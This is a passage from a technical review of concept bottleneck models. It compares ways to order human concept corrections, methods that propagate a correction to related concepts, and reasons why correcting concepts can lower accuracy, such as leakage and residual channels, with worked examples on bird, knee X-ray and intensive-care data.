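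Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on CUB, the OAI knee X-rays and CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset that has 13 concepts in their version. They compared it with correcting concepts in random order and in a fixed order, which they built on validation data by repeatedly adding the concept that helped most on average. The fixed order beat random order on all three datasets, and CooP beat the fixed order.

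The size of the gain is less clear, because the abstract gives 5 to 10 per cent over competitive baselines after five questions, while the results section gives 20 to 25 per cent over any fixed order. On CUB, uncertainty alone and influence alone each beat the fixed order, and combining them beat both.

Chauhan and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which concepts to request. It started poorly on CUB and OAI but improved quickly, ending slightly ahead of CooP on OAI. On CheXpert, it did no better than random order. They attribute this partly to the amount of data reinforcement learning needs, whereas CooP reached its best performance on CUB with less than 20 per cent of the validation set.

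The cost of each chest X-ray concept was set at 1, 3 or 10 in consultation with medical experts. A non-expert can easily recognise a fracture or a medical device, while other findings need a radiologist. CooP gave better results for the same total cost when its score included these costs. On CUB and OAI, the costs were random, so those results show only that the method can adapt to unequal costs.

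The bird photographs also show that choosing concepts by uncertainty may lead to questions that nobody can answer. In one example, the fixed order selected the bill shape and wing colour, which the encoder could already infer from the image. CooP instead selected the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. Chauhan and colleagues present this as an advantage, and in the simulation it was, because CUB stores one wing shape for the whole species. But a person looking at the same photograph couldn't see the shape of a closed wing either. Concepts that are hidden in the image are often ones that neither the encoder nor the user can judge.

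### Learning which concept to correct

Expected change and CooP both favour corrections that should change the prediction a lot, but neither ensures that the prediction moves towards the right label. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues (2023) instead train a network to choose which concept to correct next. The network takes the model's concept embeddings and a list of the concepts already corrected, and outputs a probability for each concept that could be corrected next.

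The network learns by imitating an oracle that Chauhan and colleagues had used as a benchmark. During training, the true label and concept values are known, so the oracle can try every possible next correction and pick the one that gives the true label the highest probability. The loss penalises the network whenever its choice differs from the oracle's. At test time, the network chooses without needing the true label or trying the concepts one by one. It learns together with the concept model, whose loss also rewards good predictions after corrections.

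Across five image tasks, the learned rule chose concepts at least as well as CooP and was up to about twice as fast to compute. A second network, trained to imitate the same oracle after the concept model was finished, did less well. Adding a learned rule to an existing CBM is therefore unlikely to give the full benefit.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also compared simpler rules on their own model and on an ordinary concept embedding model. Among the rules that don't use the true label, CooP and plain uncertainty consistently gave the best results, even though uncertainty needs no tuning and no extra passes through f.

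### Concepts that matter together

Scoring one concept at a time can miss corrections that work only in combination. Suppose a model with hard concepts classifies a knee as severe only if it shows both a spur and a narrowed joint space, and the model has missed both. Correcting either sign alone doesn't change the prediction, so a rule that tests them separately gives neither one priority.

Shen and colleagues choose concepts using small decision trees trained to imitate a label predictor. An image follows one path through each tree, and the concepts tested on that path form a set of up to three. The method ranks these sets by how much their contribution varies between classes, on the reasoning that a set that strongly separates the possible labels is worth checking.

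On both bird datasets, corrections chosen using the trees improved the original linear model much more than corrections chosen using the model's own weights. The linear ranking multiplied each weight by the predicted concept value and measured how much the product varied between classes. Like the contribution rule, it gives a low rank to any concept whose predicted value is near zero.

Shen and colleagues also ran tests on two text datasets, one of news articles and one of restaurant reviews. These had no human concept labels, so three doctoral students labelled a small set of texts that the model had misclassified. They then counted how many rounds of correction the model needed to reach the right answer. The trees needed the fewest rounds, and the linear ranking needed more than random order.

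In one review, a diner praised the food and service but wanted quieter music. The model predicted five stars instead of four because it gave too much weight to a concept called "Customer Expectations" that wasn't in the text. Only the trees' ranking led to the right answer, and it took one round.

The linear ranking's poor result suggests caution in prioritizing concepts directly by their weights, but the sample was small. It also included only texts that the model got wrong, so it can't show how often each method would have made a correct answer wrong.

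### Fixed orders and stopping rules in 2026

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, return to a fixed order, which they compute before training. They start with the concept that carries the most information about the label, and then repeatedly add the concept with the highest value of

I(cᵢ; y) − average of I(cᵢ; cⱼ) over the concepts cⱼ already chosen

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The second term prevents repetition. After "red breast", for example, "red chest" adds almost nothing, so a concept such as beak shape comes next.

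The model has separate label predictors that use the first 8 concepts, the first 16, the first 32 and so on. After the first 16 concepts were corrected on CUB, the predictor that used only those 16 was 88.7 per cent accurate. The full predictor, which also used the uncorrected predictions for the other 96, was 83.0 per cent accurate. It had not trained on a mix of true and predicted values.

This order beat a random one, but an order based on the weights of the full label predictor gave an almost identical curve. Neither comparison tests a fixed order against uncertainty or CooP, which adapt the order to each image. Chen and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, after three corrections. They use one of CelebA's 40 attributes, "Attractive", as the label, which should leave 39 concepts, but they count 40. If the label was also among the concepts,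 correcting it would explain the result.

They also claim that a user's effort grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts K. Their proof assumes that the user checks ever larger sets of concepts and stops once the prediction is right. The effort stays logarithmic or lower only if the chance of having to continue falls fast enough to offset the growth of the sets. On CUB, they estimate that this chance is multiplied by 0.9636 with each larger set. If the sets double in size each time (8, 16, 32), their formula gives an effort of about K to the power 0.95, which is almost linear. The stopping rule also assumes that the user can tell when the prediction is right, which a radiologist who needs the model's help may be unable to do.

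*Measuring What Matters* uses stopping rules that don't require knowing the answer. For decisions that an expert makes with the model's help, it calculates the responsiveness of a set of concepts, the probability that correcting them will change the predicted label. If the model gives a spur a probability of 0.3, and the label would change only if the spur were present, the responsiveness is 0.3. The user corrects concepts in a case only if some set has a responsiveness above 0.2.

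In the benchmark's task of classifying cartoon robots, correcting at most one of the seven concepts in this way raised a plain CBM's accuracy from 84.5 to 91.8 per cent. Correcting all the concepts of the selected robots raised it only to 92.0 per cent. These figures assume that the corrections contain no errors and that the concept set was chosen to match the labelling rule.

Because responsiveness applies to whole sets, it can detect pairs like the spur and the narrowed joint space. But the number of sets grows quickly with the number of concepts. Testing every set of three requires 280 label predictions with 7 concepts and about 1.8 million with 112.

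The second rule is for automation, where the model decides the clear cases and leaves the rest to a person. If q is the probability of a concept, its score is

q(1 − q) × (change in the label probability when the concept goes from 0 to 1) ÷ cost

with the change taken as positive. In the earlier example, with equal costs, this gives 0.006 for A and 0.090 for B. The person checks one concept at a time and stops when the model is certain enough to decide, when no remaining concept would change the label probability, or when the budget runs out.

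The benchmark applies this rule to completed Sudoku boards, where the 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block is valid. It measures the work saved as the share of boards the model decides minus the average share of concepts that a person checks. On blurred images, a plain CBM decided 70.6 per cent of the boards when the person could check up to three concepts on each uncertain board, and 88.5 per cent when there was no limit. The work saved was 66.6 per cent in both cases, because removing the limit raised the share of concepts checked by as much as the share of boards decided.

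### Picking a rule

The results suggest the following procedure.

1. Count the budget in questions that a person has to answer. If one answer settles a group of concepts, rank groups instead of single concepts. If the budget covers every concept, no ranking is necessary.
2. Remove any concept that the person can't judge from the available evidence, such as the shape of a closed wing.
3. Pool the budget if the cases arrive together. If they arrive one at a time, set a limit for each case and a threshold below which the user leaves the prediction alone.
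4. If f learned from true concept values, start with uncertainty, and try expected change as well if some concepts affect the label much more than others. After sequential or joint training, treat the expected fall in entropy with suspicion and include "no corrections" among the options.
5. If some concepts take much longer to check, divide the expected change by the cost, or use CooP and tune its weights. If the label depends on combinations of concepts, try the tree-based ranking or score small sets.
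6. Compare the candidates on held-out cases at the budget that users will really have, alongside random order and a fixed order built from validation data. A fixed order that comes close to the best rule may be preferable, because users can work from a printed checklist. If making no corrections gives the lowest error, choose a different model before choosing an order.

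## Passing a correction on to related concepts

Asking questions in a good order makes each one more useful, but in a plain CBM each answer still changes only the concepts that the question covers. Suppose the encoder gives a red-winged bird a probability of 0.1 for "red wing" and 0.9 for "black wing". If a user sets "red wing" to 1, "black wing" stays at 0.9. The label predictor f then receives high probabilities for both colours, a combination that may match no real bird and can make f predict the wrong label.

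Correcting all the wing colours as a group, as Koh and colleagues did, removes this contradiction but doesn't correct related concepts in other groups. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who corrects "yellow breast" while the model keeps its wrong value for "yellow belly", although the two usually go together. The user has to correct such related concepts separately, which increases the number of corrections needed. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that a CBM for the CUB birds needed an average of 13 corrections per photograph to go from about 68 to 90 per cent accuracy, even though each correction covered a whole group.

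Researchers have tried four main remedies: a separate network that updates the other concepts, an encoder that predicts concepts one after another, a joint distribution over the concept logits, and an energy function that scores whole combinations of concepts.

### Concept realignment

Singhi and colleagues add a small neural network between the concept encoder and f. After each correction, their procedure runs as follows:

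1. The model writes the user's values into the vector of predicted concepts.
2. The added network reads the whole vector and outputs a new probability for every concept.
3. The model restores the user's values, so the network can't overwrite them.
4. The selection rule reads the updated vector and picks the next concept to check. Once the user stops, f computes the label from the updated vector.

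The network trains on simulated sessions of corrections, from start to finish, while the finished CBM stays frozen. After each simulated correction, the loss compares the network's outputs with the true concept values. This requires no labels beyond those used to train the CBM.

The update also helps the selection rule. Once a user has confirmed a yellow breast, "yellow belly" becomes less uncertain, so the uncertainty rule can select a different concept to ask about next. When the rule kept using the encoder's original predictions, realignment still helped, but much less.

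Singhi and colleagues tested the method on CUB, AwA2 and eight of the CelebA face attributes, correcting the most uncertain concepts first. On CUB, a sequentially trained CBM reached its maximum accuracy of 93.9 per cent after about 16 corrections with realignment and about 24 without. On AwA2, reaching 98 per cent accuracy took 12 corrections with realignment and 19 without. Realignment had a larger effect on the concept values. Reducing the concept loss to a tenth took 11 corrections instead of 23 on CUB, and about 16 instead of more than 60 on AwA2.

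Averaged over the whole intervention curve, realignment raised task accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points on CUB and 0.4 on AwA2, based on the areas under the published curves. These gains are modest partly because the curves with and without realignment both flatten out near the top.

CUB and AwA2 are also unusually favourable to this method. All images in a class share the same concept values, so CUB contains at most 200 different concept vectors and AwA2 at most 50. A network that recognises the species from a few corrected values can fill in the rest without learning how wing and belly features are related in individual birds. On CelebA, where attributes describe individual faces, realignment lowered the average concept loss along the curve by only about 4 per cent, compared with 53 per cent on CUB and 73 per cent on AwA2. Singhi and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to CelebA's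 fewer and noisier concepts, which is also plausible.

The added network adapts to the order of corrections used in training. When users corrected concepts in random order, a network trained on corrections ordered by uncertainty did worse than one trained on random order. A hospital that changes its selection rule should therefore retrain the network.

### Predicting concepts one after another

An autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in a fixed sequence, and each prediction takes the earlier concepts as input. For two concepts A and B, this means

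p(A, B | x) = p(A | x) · p(B | x, A)

Suppose the model gives "yellow breast" a probability of 0.3 for one bird. It gives "yellow belly" a probability of 0.9 if the breast is yellow and 0.2 if it isn't, or 0.41 overall. If the user confirms that the breast is yellow, the model recalculates the probability of "yellow belly", which rises to 0.9.

Passing a correction backwards is harder. If the user confirms the yellow belly instead, rerunning the later steps leaves the probability of a yellow breast at 0.3. Bayes' rule updates it to 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66. With 112 concepts, there are far too many combinations to add up exactly, so a model has to approximate the result by drawing samples and giving more weight to those that fit the correction.

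Havasi and colleagues built an encoder of this kind. According to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, predicting the concepts one after another makes the model more accurate but slower to run.

### A joint distribution over the logits

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a joint distribution over the concept logits, with a mean μ from the encoder and a covariance matrix Σ. The off-diagonal entries of Σ describe which logits are likely to be too high or too low together. A penalty during training discourages unnecessary links between concepts.

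When a user corrects a set of concepts S, the model first chooses new logits η′ for them. It then updates the remaining concepts R with the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution:

new mean of R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′ − μ_S)

new covariance of R = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

The bracket in the first line is the size of the correction, and the matrices in front of it determine how much the correction changes each remaining concept. The model then samples concept values from the updated distribution and averages f's predictions over the samples.

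For example, take a knee X-ray where the mean logit is −1 for a bone spur and −0.5 for a narrowed joint space. Both variances are 1, and the correlation is 0.8. A radiologist confirms the spur, and the model sets its logit to 2. The logit for narrowing becomes

−0.5 + 0.8 × (2 − (−1)) = 1.9

The probability at the mean logit rises from 0.38 to 0.87, whereas a plain CBM would leave it at 0.38. The variance of the narrowing logit falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, because the correction removes some of the uncertainty.

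The size of the update depends on the new spur logit, so the choice of 2 matters. The model's own confidence-region rule moves the logits towards the user's answers, but only as far as this condition allows:

(η′ − μ_S)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′ − μ_S) ≤ χ²

where χ² is a limit taken from the chi-squared distribution. For one corrected concept and a 95 per cent region, the limit is 3.84. The spur logit can then rise by √3.84 = 1.96, to 0.96, and narrowing rises to 1.07, a probability of 0.74. The value of 2 used above lies outside the region.

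The region also makes it harder for a user to contradict the learned correlation. Suppose the radiologist confirms the spur and marks narrowing as absent. The limit for two corrected concepts is 5.99. Because the model has learned that the signs tend to occur together, the spur logit can rise by at most 1.47, to 0.47. This gives a probability of only 0.61 for a sign she has just confirmed. Setting the corrected concepts to values close to 0 or 1 avoids this problem.

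### What the distribution adds, and adding it later

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (October 2025) leaves a trained CBM unchanged, uses its predictions as the means, and trains only a small module for the covariances. A second version trains that module on simulated corrections of 20 per cent of the concepts. The results below are for CUB, with one covariance matrix for all images. The two middle columns give the average task accuracy along the intervention curve.

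| Model | Accuracy before corrections (%) | Average, most uncertain first (%) | Average, random order (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM with hard concepts | 67.4 | 95.5 | 89.3 | 120 |
| Stochastic CBM | 65.5 | 96.7 | 90.9 | 136 |
| Post-hoc version | 68.4 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 12 |
| Post-hoc version, trained on corrections | 68.2 | 97.0 | 88.5 | 235 |

The times for the post-hoc versions don't include training the original CBM.

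Modelling the dependencies raised the average by little more than a percentage point when users corrected the most uncertain concepts first. The gain was larger when they corrected concepts in random order. A stochastic CBM with a separate covariance matrix for each image then averaged 92.3 per cent, against 89.3 per cent for the plain CBM. Passing corrections on therefore seems to help most when the corrections are poorly chosen.

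Training on simulated corrections (the last row of the table) gave the best result when concepts were corrected in order of uncertainty, but the worst in random order, below the plain CBM. According to the paper's text, both post-hoc versions beat the plain CBM in random order, but this contradicts the paper's own table.

The lightweight post-hoc version also improved more slowly than the full stochastic CBM over the first few corrections, which are the ones that matter in practice because people make so few. Its main advantage may be that switching off the added module restores the original CBM's predictions exactly, which could matter to a hospital whose regulator has approved that model.

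### Updating a residual channel too

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) puts the residual activations into the same normal distribution as the concepts to keep the residual channel from counteracting a correction. When the radiologist marks a spur as absent, the conditional formula can then also shift the residual activations that tend to vary with the spur.

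They tested the model on versions of CUB and AwA2 with most of the concepts removed. With 22 of CUB's 112 concepts, it was 68.2 per cent accurate before any corrections, compared with 49.0 for an ordinary stochastic CBM and 64.8 for a concept embedding model. With 9 of AwA2's 85 concepts, it was 91.8 per cent accurate, compared with 68.4 for the stochastic CBM and 91.9 for the concept embedding model. Corrections still improved its accuracy, which passed 90 per cent on the reduced CUB once every remaining concept was correct. On that dataset, it was also more accurate than the concept embedding model when users corrected only a few concepts.

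The contribution of the residual channel update is less clear. The training loss also included a term that penalises wrong labels after all the concepts are set to their true values. Without that term, a model with 500 residual activations barely responded to corrections, even though the formula still updated its residual channel. Marcou and colleagues compare versions with and without the term, but both update the channel, so the comparison can't isolate the update's effect.

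The update can fail even when a concept and a residual activation rise and fall together from one image to the next. Their means may vary together, but if the model has learned no covariance between them within a single image, correcting the concept does not change the activation. The covariance matrix also grows with the square of the number of variables. With 22 concepts, going from 20 residual activations to 500 increases the number of distinct entries from 903 to 136,503.

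### Energy-based models

The normal distribution links logits in pairs and in straight lines. Xu and colleagues wanted to capture more complicated relations, such as a belly colour that depends on the breast and the back together. They train three neural networks that each output an energy, a number that is low when their inputs fit together. The total is

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c · E_concept(x, c) + λ_g · E_global(c, y)

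The first network compares the image with the label, the second compares the image with the concepts, and the third compares the concepts with the label. To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts and label with the lowest total energy. It lets their values vary between 0 and 1 during the search and rounds them at the end. After a correction, it keeps the corrected concept fixed and uses the energies to compute the probabilities of the other concepts.

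Suppose the second network gives an energy of 0.5 to "yellow belly" and 0.2 to its absence. From the image alone, the probability of a yellow belly is 1/(1 + e^0.3) = 0.43. The user then confirms a yellow breast. For the species in question, the third network gives an energy of 0.1 to a yellow breast with a yellow belly and 1.5 to a yellow breast without a yellow belly. If both weights λ are 1, the total energies are 0.6 and 1.7, and the probability of a yellow belly rises to 0.75.

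*Measuring What Matters* tested an energy-based CBM on its cartoon robots. All the corrections below were perfect. The first set contains the concepts in the rule that generated the labels. In the second, CLIP, an image-and-text model, supplied the concept labels for training.

| Concept set | No corrections (%) | Up to 1 (%) | Up to 3 (%) | All concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the labelling rule | 87.3 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 91.0 |
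| Concepts labelled by CLIP | 83.8 | 66.2 | 63.1 | 72.9 |

With the first set, a plain CBM gained more than 7 points from a single correction, while the energy-based model lost 2.3. The loss may be partly noise, since the standard errors are more than a point, but a model designed to make better use of corrections should have gained.

*Measuring What Matters* concludes that accuracy collapsed with CLIP's labels because the models had come to depend on leakage, which any intervention destroys. When the researchers replaced each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to 0 or 1, accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though rounding supplied no new information about the robots.

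That explanation doesn't fit the first set, where true values helped more than the model's own rounded answers. One possibility is that the energy-based model loses useful information when someone corrects a concept. Before the correction, it uses its encoding of the image to predict both the label and the concepts, but afterward it may stop using the encoding to predict the label directly.

The robots also come in every combination of body parts, so a round head doesn't help predict the shape of the feet, and a method like this has almost no relationships between concepts to use. The test therefore shows that an energy-based model can respond badly to true corrections, but not how well the model passes them on when concepts are related.

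### Correlated corrections in intensive care

The simplest rule needs no new model. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, shift every other concept in proportion to its correlation with the corrected one:

new cⱼ = cⱼ + corr(cⱼ, cₖ) × (change in cₖ)

If the user corrects several concepts, the shifts add up. The study concerns acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure that is often missing from hospital records. It uses data from 1,953 intensive-care patients labelled by an expert clinician, and 14 concepts, most of them scores for the failure of particular organs. A second model adds concepts that a language model extracts from clinical notes, such as pneumonia or heart failure.

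Narain and colleagues corrected three concepts at once in the patients each model had misclassified, choosing the three that had fixed the most errors when corrected alone. Setting these concepts to their true values fixed 24 of the plain CBM's 77 missed cases when the other concepts were left unchanged, and 38 when correlated corrections updated them too. The number of false alarms fixed rose from 40 to 42 out of 46. In the model with clinical notes, correlated corrections fixed all 22 missed cases and all 55 false alarms, up from 18 and 45.

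Narain and colleagues didn't apply the corrections to patients the model had classified correctly, so these numbers don't measure any harm the corrections might do. With only two possible labels, any change large enough to flip the prediction fixes a misclassified patient, but the same change could make a correct prediction wrong.

Another test by Narain and colleagues suggests that this problem is real. They set each concept to its average over the training patients instead of its true value, though the average contains no information about the individual patient. Without correlated shifts, this recovered 26 of the 77 missed cases, two more than the true values did. Their counts of recovered cases therefore can't establish that the shifts made the concept values more accurate.

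The rule also has a mathematical weakness because it uses correlations between concepts across patients, which don't depend on how confident the model's predictions are for this patient. Suppose the model correctly predicts a kidney score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the user raises the heart score by 0.5 and the correlation is 0.6, the rule raises the kidney score to 1.2, which is off the scale. The conditional normal formula would barely change a score that the model had predicted with certainty.

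Adding up the shifts can also count the same evidence twice. If a user corrects two nearly identical scores, each correction shifts the kidney score by the full amount. The term Σ_SS⁻¹ in the normal formula prevents this by accounting for the overlap between the corrected concepts.

### When the learned relation is wrong

A model that passes corrections on can also create errors that a plain CBM would not. Suppose most of the training X-rays came from patients with advanced arthritis, who usually had spurs and narrowing together. A clinic then uses the model on patients in whom the two signs are unrelated. For the patient in the earlier example, confirming the spur still raises the probability of narrowing from 0.38 to 0.87. If the joint space is normal, an accurate correction has made the model's prediction about narrowing wrong. The uncertainty rule makes this error harder to catch, because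 0.87 counts as more certain than 0.38, so narrowing moves down the list of concepts to check.

Such side effects may occur even without a change of setting. On both versions of AwA2, Marcou and colleagues found that the first few corrections slightly worsened their model's concept predictions, measured by how well each concept's score separated images with the concept from images without it. Further corrections reversed the decline. An ordinary stochastic CBM showed a similar decline on the full dataset. Both models used the percentile rule to set the corrected logits, and this rule handles rare concepts badly, so the learned correlations may not be the cause.

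A direct test would replay true corrections on held-out cases from the place where the model will be used. For each correction, one can count how many uncorrected concepts go from wrong to right and how many go from right to wrong, since average accuracy does not show the second number.

A covariance also has no direction, so a stochastic CBM passes a correction from effect to cause as well as from cause to effect. Causal concept graph models, which Dominici and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead arrange the concepts in a graph of causes and effects and pass an intervention only from cause to effect. For example, cartilage loss narrows the joint space, so setting cartilage loss to "present" would change the value for narrowing, but a correction to narrowing would not affect cartilage loss.

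Which behaviour is right depends on what the user means by the change. A radiologist who corrects a misread joint space is adding evidence about the patient, which should also change the estimate of cartilage loss. If she instead wants to know what would happen if treatment widened the joint space, the estimate should stay the same, because widening the space doesn't restore cartilage. A covariance's lack of direction is therefore an advantage for ordinary corrections, while a causal graph is better suited to the hypothetical question if its arrows are right.

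## Why correcting concepts can lower accuracy

Using a correction to update other concepts can make a correct value wrong. A plain CBM avoids that risk because it changes only the values the user sets, but its predicted label can still get worse when those values are correct. The label predictor f learned to map particular inputs to labels, and a correct value helps only if f responds to it as the user expects.

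### Harm after some corrections and after all of them

Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as a rise in average task loss. Let S be the set of concepts that someone corrects, and let ĉ⁽ˢ⁾ be the concept vector with true values for the concepts in S and the encoder's predictions for the rest. Any residual activations r stay as they were. The average loss is

R(S) = E[ L(y, f(ĉ⁽ˢ⁾, r)) ]

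and the harm from correcting S is

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where ∅ stands for no corrections. Correcting S is harmful if η(S) is above zero and safe otherwise. This is intervenability with the sign reversed, for a user who always corrects the same concepts and never makes a mistake.

Endpoint harm remains after the user has corrected every concept, while partial harm occurs when the user has corrected only some. A radiologist who checks two signs out of ten faces only partial harm, so she learns little from testing a model with all ten corrected.

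Verghese and colleagues also describe a stricter requirement, that no additional correction should raise the loss. Suppose the loss is 0.69 before any corrections, 0.40 after one and 0.55 after two. Neither correction set is harmful, because both losses are below 0.69, but the second correction violates the stricter requirement because it raised the loss from 0.40 to 0.55. A model that meets this requirement can't have partial or endpoint harm.

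A harmful correction can raise the loss without changing any answers, so accuracy may stay the same. The definition also averages over cases, so a correction that counts as safe can still turn some patients' right answers into wrong ones.

### Concept values that carry something else

Correcting concepts can increase a jointly trained model's error if training gave the concept labels too little weight. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues normally set this weight, λ, to 1, but they also trained a control model with λ = 0.01. The control model's predicted concepts matched the true values less closely, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased its error. The same corrections reduced the other models' error.

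The same λ of 0.01 gave high concept accuracy on the bird photographs. The two tasks use different losses, so a weight that works for one can be far too small for the other.

In a synthetic task from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025), the label is 1 if either of two concepts is present. With a low weight (λ = 0.01), the predicted values for the first concept followed the label more closely than they followed the concept itself. If only the second concept is present, the value for the first may therefore be high because the label is 1. A user who correctly sets that value to 0 removes evidence that f was using to get the right answer.

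Because of leakage, confirming concepts can lower task accuracy even when every concept prediction is right. Suppose two equally common classes of knee both have a bone spur, so the true value is 1 for every knee. The encoder outputs 0.9 for one class and 0.6 for the other, and f separates them at 0.75, so task accuracy is 100 per cent. Concept accuracy is also 100 per cent, because both values round to 1. When a radiologist confirms the spurs, f receives 1 for every knee and puts them all in the same class, so task accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

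Her corrections were all true, but they erased the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. No label predictor could exceed 50 per cent accuracy using only the true spur value, so the original accuracy depended on information that the concept doesn't contain. The intervention curve for such a model starts at high accuracy and falls towards the accuracy achievable from the true concepts alone.

Accuracy can also fall well below that level. Parisini and colleagues compared two CBMs on 3dshapes, a dataset of simple rendered objects. Both had perfect concept and task accuracy before any corrections. After all the concepts were corrected, the model trained with λ = 0.1 still had perfect task accuracy, but the one trained with λ = 0.01 fell to about 33 per cent. A label predictor trained on the true concept values reached 100 per cent, so the concepts were sufficient for the task.

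### A label predictor that never saw true values

Sequential and joint training fit f only to predicted values, which can cause harm without any leakage. Suppose a knee is severe only if it has both a spur and a narrowed joint space. The encoder always gets narrowing right, outputting 0 or 1, but it is timid about spurs, outputting 0.4 when one is present and 0.2 when it is absent. To compensate, f learns a large weight for the spur:

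score = 20 × spur + 4 × narrowing − 10

A positive score means "severe". The table shows what happens when a radiologist replaces the spur value with the true one.

| Spur | Narrowing | Score before correction | Score after correction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 2 | 14 | Severe |
| Present | Absent | −2 | 10 | Not severe |
| Absent | Present | −2 | −6 | Not severe |
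| Absent | Absent | −6 | −10 | Not severe |

Before correction, the model classifies every knee correctly. After correction, it wrongly classifies a knee with a spur and no narrowing as severe, because a spur value of 1 outweighs everything else. If the four kinds of knee are equally common, accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent. The values 0.4 and 0.2 gave f no information beyond whether a spur was present, and the two concepts fully determine the label.

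With an f like this, the error tends to rise towards the end of the curve because each correction moves the input further from the training data.

This may help explain why Shin and colleagues found that corrections raised the error on SkinCon under every training scheme except the independent one. One of the joint models passed probabilities to f, so the difficulty of choosing a logit for "present" can't fully explain the increase.

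Shin and colleagues suggest that SkinCon's limited concepts led the models to rely on leakage, which the corrections removed. This is plausible because the error stayed high even after they corrected every concept. But it is only a hypothesis, and the error could also have risen because f was never trained on true concept values.

Comparing the fully corrected sequential and joint models with an independently trained f could separate the two explanations, because the independent f shows how well the target can be predicted from the true concepts. If the corrected models had much higher error, they would be handling the true values badly. If their error were about the same, the rise in error after correction would reflect the loss of leaked information.

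### Missing concepts and a residual channel

Missing concepts limit how much corrections help, but they don't necessarily make corrections harmful. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the concepts in synthetic tests and corrected all the others, an error of about 13 per cent remained. With no concepts hidden, the error fell to zero.

Correcting a concept is more likely to lower accuracy when a residual channel makes up for what the predicted concepts lack. Suppose f predicts the arthritis grade by adding the spur's severity to one residual activation. The encoder predicts a severity of 1 when the true value is 2. The residual activation, which the model computes from the same image, adds the missing 1, so f correctly predicts a grade of 2. When a radiologist corrects the severity to 2, the residual activation still adds 1, and the predicted grade rises to 3.

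More generally, f can learn which residual activations usually accompany the encoder's predictions, including its mistakes. Verghese and colleagues argue that correcting only the concepts creates combinations of concepts and residual activations that were absent from f's training data. The accuracy curve starts high, because the residual channel helps even before any concept is corrected, and then stays flat or falls.

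Espinosa Zarlenga found that accuracy stayed flat or fell as concepts were corrected in several models trained on CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. These included hybrid models with large residual channels, joint models that pass logits to f, and concept embedding models trained without random corrections. But correcting concepts did improve hybrid models with small residual channels.

### Errors that cancel each other

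Two mistakes can also offset each other. Suppose a label predictor uses two concepts, a and b:

score = 2a − 2b + 0.5

Both concepts are absent, but the encoder predicts that both are present, perhaps because one smudge on the image looks like two signs. The correct class is positive.

| Concepts corrected | Values that f receives | Score | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
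| Only a | (0, 1) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Only b | (1, 0) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

Correcting only a makes the answer wrong, and correcting b as well makes it right again. Correcting only b makes the model more confident in the right answer, but only because the false value of a still raises the score and the false value of b no longer offsets it. If the user picks the first concept at random, the average loss for this case rises from 0.47 to 0.89 after one correction and returns to 0.47 after two.

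Cancelling errors therefore make accuracy dip partway along the curve and recover by the end. A test that looks for harm only at the endpoint would miss them. Correcting a and b together would avoid the dip, which is one reason to group concepts that the encoder tends to get wrong at the same time.

### "Not visible" recorded as "absent"

Sometimes accuracy falls because of the value a concept is corrected to. When part of a bird is hidden in a photograph, it is common to set all the concepts for that part to zero. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on CUB photographs for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly. Corrections should have made no difference, but the error kept rising as they corrected more concepts, eventually reaching more than seven times its starting value.

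Shin and colleagues give the example of a black tern whose wings are out of sight. Setting "black wing" to 0 marks the wings as not black, although black wings are typical of the species. The training data labels every bird with the usual features of its species, so f was trained on black terns with this concept set to 1. When a feature isn't visible, it is safer to leave the encoder's prediction unchanged.

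This case falls outside Verghese and colleagues' definition of intervention harm because the zeros aren't true values, but it looks the same on an intervention curve. The error rises from the first few corrections, even when the encoder made no mistakes. This cause is also the easiest to fix.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage is harder to spot, because concept accuracy doesn't reveal it. Parisini and colleagues measure it with two scores. The concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

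max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. The score measures how much more the predicted value reveals about the label than the true value does, as a share of the total uncertainty about the label. In the example with 0.9 and 0.6, the true spur value says nothing about which of the two classes a knee belongs to, while the predicted value identifies the class exactly. The score is therefore 1, the maximum.

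The interconcept leakage score for concepts i and j is

max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

It measures how much more closely two concepts are related in the model than in the true values. If spurs and narrowing are unrelated in patients, but the encoder raises both values whenever a knee looks unhealthy, this score will be above zero. Averaging each score over the concepts, or over pairs of concepts, gives a figure for the whole model.

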